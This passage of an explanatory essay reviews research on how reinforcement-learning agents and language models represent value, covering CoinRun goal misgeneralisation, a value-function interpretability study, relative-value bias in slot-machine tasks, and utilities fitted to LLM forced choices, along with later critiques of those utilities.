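Gradient descent from zero changes each weight in proportion to its input, so it ends with a weight of 1 on the coin and 3 on the wall. The coin then contributes 1 point to the value and the wall contributes 9. When the coin is moved to the middle of the level, the critic assigns 1 to the coin and 9 to the bare end wall, although their true values are 10 and 0.

This critic values the bare wall 8 points above the displaced coin, whereas a coarse critic would give them nearly the same value. The real critic gave a scene the same value with or without a coin. But a lack of capacity was not the cause, because agents of the same kind learned to go for the coin once their training levels required it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and placing it randomly in more levels reduced it further.

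The example also shows why a few such levels can be enough. If 1% of the training situations contain only the coin and another 1% only the wall, the only weights that fit every situation are 10 and 0. Gradient descent reaches them, though it takes about 550 times as long as fitting the common case.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level coped with coins anywhere in the level at test time. Langosco and colleagues found slower improvement in a maze game where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. It kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

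Features other than position can also take the place of the goal. Another maze agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had determined whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference must come from the network or the training method. In a third game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. After training where keys were scarce, they were tested where keys were plentiful. There they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

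### Features inside the value function

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at what a CoinRun value function responds to. Their agent failed on only about 1 in 200 levels. Because the coin is the only reward, the agent's value function estimates the probability of completing the level, with a slight discount for delay. They grouped a hidden layer's activity into features and used attribution to estimate how much each part of the layer raises or lowers an output. Many of the features corresponded to objects such as coins, enemies, buzzsaws and walls.

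Some sudden changes in the value estimate came from misidentified objects. The estimate once rose from 95% to 98% for one step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, looked like a coin. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching grey-blue character looked like a buzzsaw against a mottled background.

To check that the agent's behaviour depended on one of these features, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to make it blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, the share was 32.20%, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them.

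This value function responded to something that looked like a coin, while the critic network in Langosco and colleagues' study did not respond to real coins. The results do not directly conflict, because the two groups used different networks and slightly different versions of the game. The false coin also appeared next to a wall, so the response to it does not show that the network would value a coin in the open.

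Hilton and colleagues propose a "diversity hypothesis" that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are varied enough. To test it, they varied the number of training levels and trained two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged what share of each network's features made sense. The table shows averages over agents and researchers.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Interpretable features |
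|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

With 100 levels, the value rose smoothly during each level, which suggests that the network had memorised how long the level lasted. Its features picked out irrelevant background objects. The researchers' judgements were subjective. They could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

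Even if varied training helps, it can only help agents distinguish features that vary separately. Agents can train on 100,000 different layouts and still have no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level if the coin is always there.

### Slot machines learned in separate pairs

Language models can also learn the value of an option from a prompt, without any change to their weights. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025), in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, tested whether the models learn how much an option pays or only whether it beats the alternative. They adapted five tasks from experiments with people. Each option was a slot machine named by a letter, and the goal was to win as much as possible.

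In the clearest task in the preprint *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), eight machines came in four fixed pairs, with average payoffs of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. The model chose from each pair 15 times, in mixed order, and its prompt included both machines' payoffs from every earlier round. It then chose between every possible pairing of the eight machines, with no further feedback.

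In some of the new choices, relative and absolute value favor different machines. For example, the $18 machine was the better of its original pair and the $21 machine was the worse of its pair, but the $21 machine pays more. Of the 28 possible pairings, 12 match two winners or two losers. In the other 16, the machine that won its original pair pays more in 10 and less in 6. A chooser that always took the higher-paying machine would therefore pick the former winner in 62.5% of these 16 pairings. A higher rate indicates a bias towards relative value.

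Hayes and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, in versions available in early 2024. They ran every combination of model, task and prompt 30 times. The standard prompt listed only the payoffs, and the comparison prompt also stated how the payoffs in each round compared. The table shows how often the models chose the option that had usually won in its original group.

| Task | Perfect chooser | Standard prompt | Comparison prompt |
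|---|---|---|---|
| Four pairs, steady payoffs ($15 to $36) | 62.5% | 72.1% | 92.6% |
| Four pairs, small and large wins and losses | 62.5% | 64.3% | 77.6% |
| Four pairs, the usual winner sometimes worse on average | 50.0% | 57.7% | 72.1% |
| Two pairs, one point or nothing | 75.0% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| Two pairs and two groups of three | 96.9% | 81.1% | 93.6% |

With the comparison prompt, the bias was significant in every task except the last, which could hardly have revealed a bias because it contained no choices in which a former winner paid less. In the first task, a rate of 92.6% means that the models chose the lower-paying machine in at least 80% of the conflicts. With the standard prompt, they did so in at least 26%.

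The comparison prompt raised accuracy on the original groups from 74.6% to 81.5%, averaged over all tasks, and lowered it on the final test from 77.1% to 73.4%. People show the same trade-off. Making options easier to compare helps them learn which is better within a pair, but makes them worse at choosing between options from different pairs. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that people in the original experiment frequently chose former winners over former losers that paid more. Hayes and colleagues did not test people under matching conditions, so we can compare the pattern in people and models but not its size. People also have to remember the payoffs, whereas the models had them all in the prompt and only needed to average them.

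A simple formula described most of the choices well:

value = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

Absolute value is a payoff's position within the range of all payoffs so far, from 0 to 1. Relative value is its position within the current round, so with two machines it is 1 for the higher payoff and 0 for the lower. The weight on relative value, ω, averaged 0.11 with the standard prompt and 0.26 with the comparison prompt. For example, if payoffs range from $12 to $39, an $18 machine that paid more than its partner is worth 0.31 with ω at 0.11, and a $21 machine that paid less than its partner is worth 0.30. With ω at 0.26, the values are 0.42 and 0.25. Preferring the $18 machine to the $33 one, which also paid less than its partner, requires an ω above 0.36. With the comparison prompt, every model except GPT-4 had this preference in the first task.

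GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four models on the final test but had the strongest relative value bias. In a version of the first task with only two pairs, it chose the $21 machine over the $18 one in only 1 of 57 attempts. The models were told not to explain their choices, which probably affected the results a great deal. The earlier study nearly eliminated the bias by telling models to estimate the payoffs before choosing, so models that reason before they answer may show much less of it.

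Hayes and colleagues also studied Gemma 7B, a model without chat tuning. It chose former winners 61% of the time with the standard prompt and 91% with the comparison prompt. They then tested which of the 3,072 units in its last hidden layer tracked the difference in value between the two machines on offer. With the standard prompt, 19% of units tracked the difference in absolute value and 3% tracked the difference in relative value. With the comparison prompt, 2% tracked the absolute difference and 72% tracked the relative one. The added comparisons had apparently made the absolute values coarser. These results are only correlations, because Hayes and colleagues did not edit the units to see whether the model's choices changed. Hilton and colleagues did run that kind of test on their game agent.

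### Utilities fitted to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked about outcomes in the world instead of payoffs in a game. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with "A" or "B" as the only allowed answers. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes.

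They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, an outcome's utility varies from one question to the next around a mean μ with a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, x wins 84% of the time. If y's variance is 8, x wins only 63% of the time. A large variance therefore marks an outcome that the model places inconsistently. It measures variation between answers by one trained model, not between training runs.

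Larger models fitted this description better. Random choices between each pair of three outcomes would produce a preference cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse) a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. A linear map from a model's hidden state for a single outcome could also predict that outcome's utility, more accurately in larger models. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

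Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve, a ln N + b, to a language model's utility for saving N lives in each country, and used it to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan appeared to be worth about ten in the United States. But exchange rates exaggerate small differences in utility. If two countries have the same a, the rate between them is exp((b₂ − b₁)/a). If a is 0.5, an error of 0.5 in one of the b's changes the rate by a factor of 2.7.

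Reasoning before answering may also bring the rates much closer to 1, according to a comment by Mazeika quoted in the online discussion *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates*. If so, the original figures reflect snap judgements, much like choosing between slot machines without estimating their payoffs.

### Position, indifference and cycles

The order in which the outcomes were listed affected some answers. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o consistently picked the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

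This evidence supports averaging over the two orders more strongly than it supports the claim that the model is indifferent. Suppose a model slightly prefers the money, with log-odds of 0.5 for choosing it when position has no effect, and that listing either outcome as option A adds 2 to that outcome's log-odds. The model will usually answer "A" in both orders. Averaged over the two, it will pick the money 55% of the time instead of 62%, which makes it look almost indifferent. A large enough change in the sum would still overcome the effect of position, and averaging would still improve the fit. An even split could also mean that the model cannot distinguish the two outcomes by value, which the forced choice hides because the model cannot abstain.

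Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, punctuation, wording and option labels of the prompts they gave two OpenAI models, and the utilities remained highly correlated. This answers the simplest form of the objection that the results depend on the prompt. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) raises a broader concern about surveys of language models' cultural values, which can give an incomplete picture when they rely on narrow experiments and selective evidence.

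*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presents a more serious challenge. If a model had a single ranking plus independent noise, its choices should form cycles only by chance. The paper reports that language models' choices are inconsistent in a structured way that such noise does not explain, even when the prompt and option order are fixed. Several rankings in one model could produce this structure. For example, a model that ranks three outcomes ABC, BCA or CAB, each a third of the time, produces the same two-to-one cycle as the judges in the earlier three-response example, and no single set of scores can match that cycle.

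Newer models still fit a single ranking well by the usual measure. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices that the researchers had left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. (The paper's larger argument is that these preferences often fail to act as incentives for behaviour.)

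Both results can be true. Most pairs of outcomes may differ enough in value that any reasonable ranking would predict the choice, and the cycles may occur mostly among outcomes that are close in value. Among 500 outcomes there are about 20.7 million sets of three, so even a 1% rate would mean about 200,000 cycles. Numerical answers are a stricter test than choices, because the sizes of the differences also have to agree. If moving from A to B is worth $10 and from B to C $5, moving from A to C should be worth $15. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether one stable utility in dollars could reproduce the average of models' numerical judgements, and concluded that the judgements are not consistent.

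### Whether unusual options differ

Neither Hayes and colleagues nor Mazeika and colleagues varied how rare the options were in training. The slot machines were equally new to the models, and each task split its learning rounds evenly among the groups. A simple extension would show one pair three times and another thirty times, although this would vary rarity in the prompt rather than in the training data.

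The 500 outcomes range from the ordinary to the strange, including one in which Japan grants citizenship to some AIs, but Mazeika and colleagues did not sort them by how often anything similar appears in training text. If models made only coarse value distinctions among unusual outcomes, the fitted means for good and bad ones would be close together. A high variance would instead mean that a model's answers about an outcome were not consistent with a stable place in the ranking.

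Mazeika and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens, and report that the new preferences generalised to new scenarios. They drew 12,746 questions from 373 outcomes and trained on four fifths of them, or about 55 questions per outcome. Most test questions would therefore have paired outcomes the model had already seen in other questions, making them new combinations rather than unfamiliar options, as the first section uses those terms.

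The closest evidence on whether values vary arbitrarily between models comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who found that the utilities of more capable models were more similar, even across developers. They attribute this to overlapping pretraining data. Values that depended mainly on a random seed would not converge in this way. But the similarity is measured over a whole list of outcomes, so models could have similar utilities for outcomes involving kayaks and asteroids and still differ arbitrarily on citizenship for AIs.
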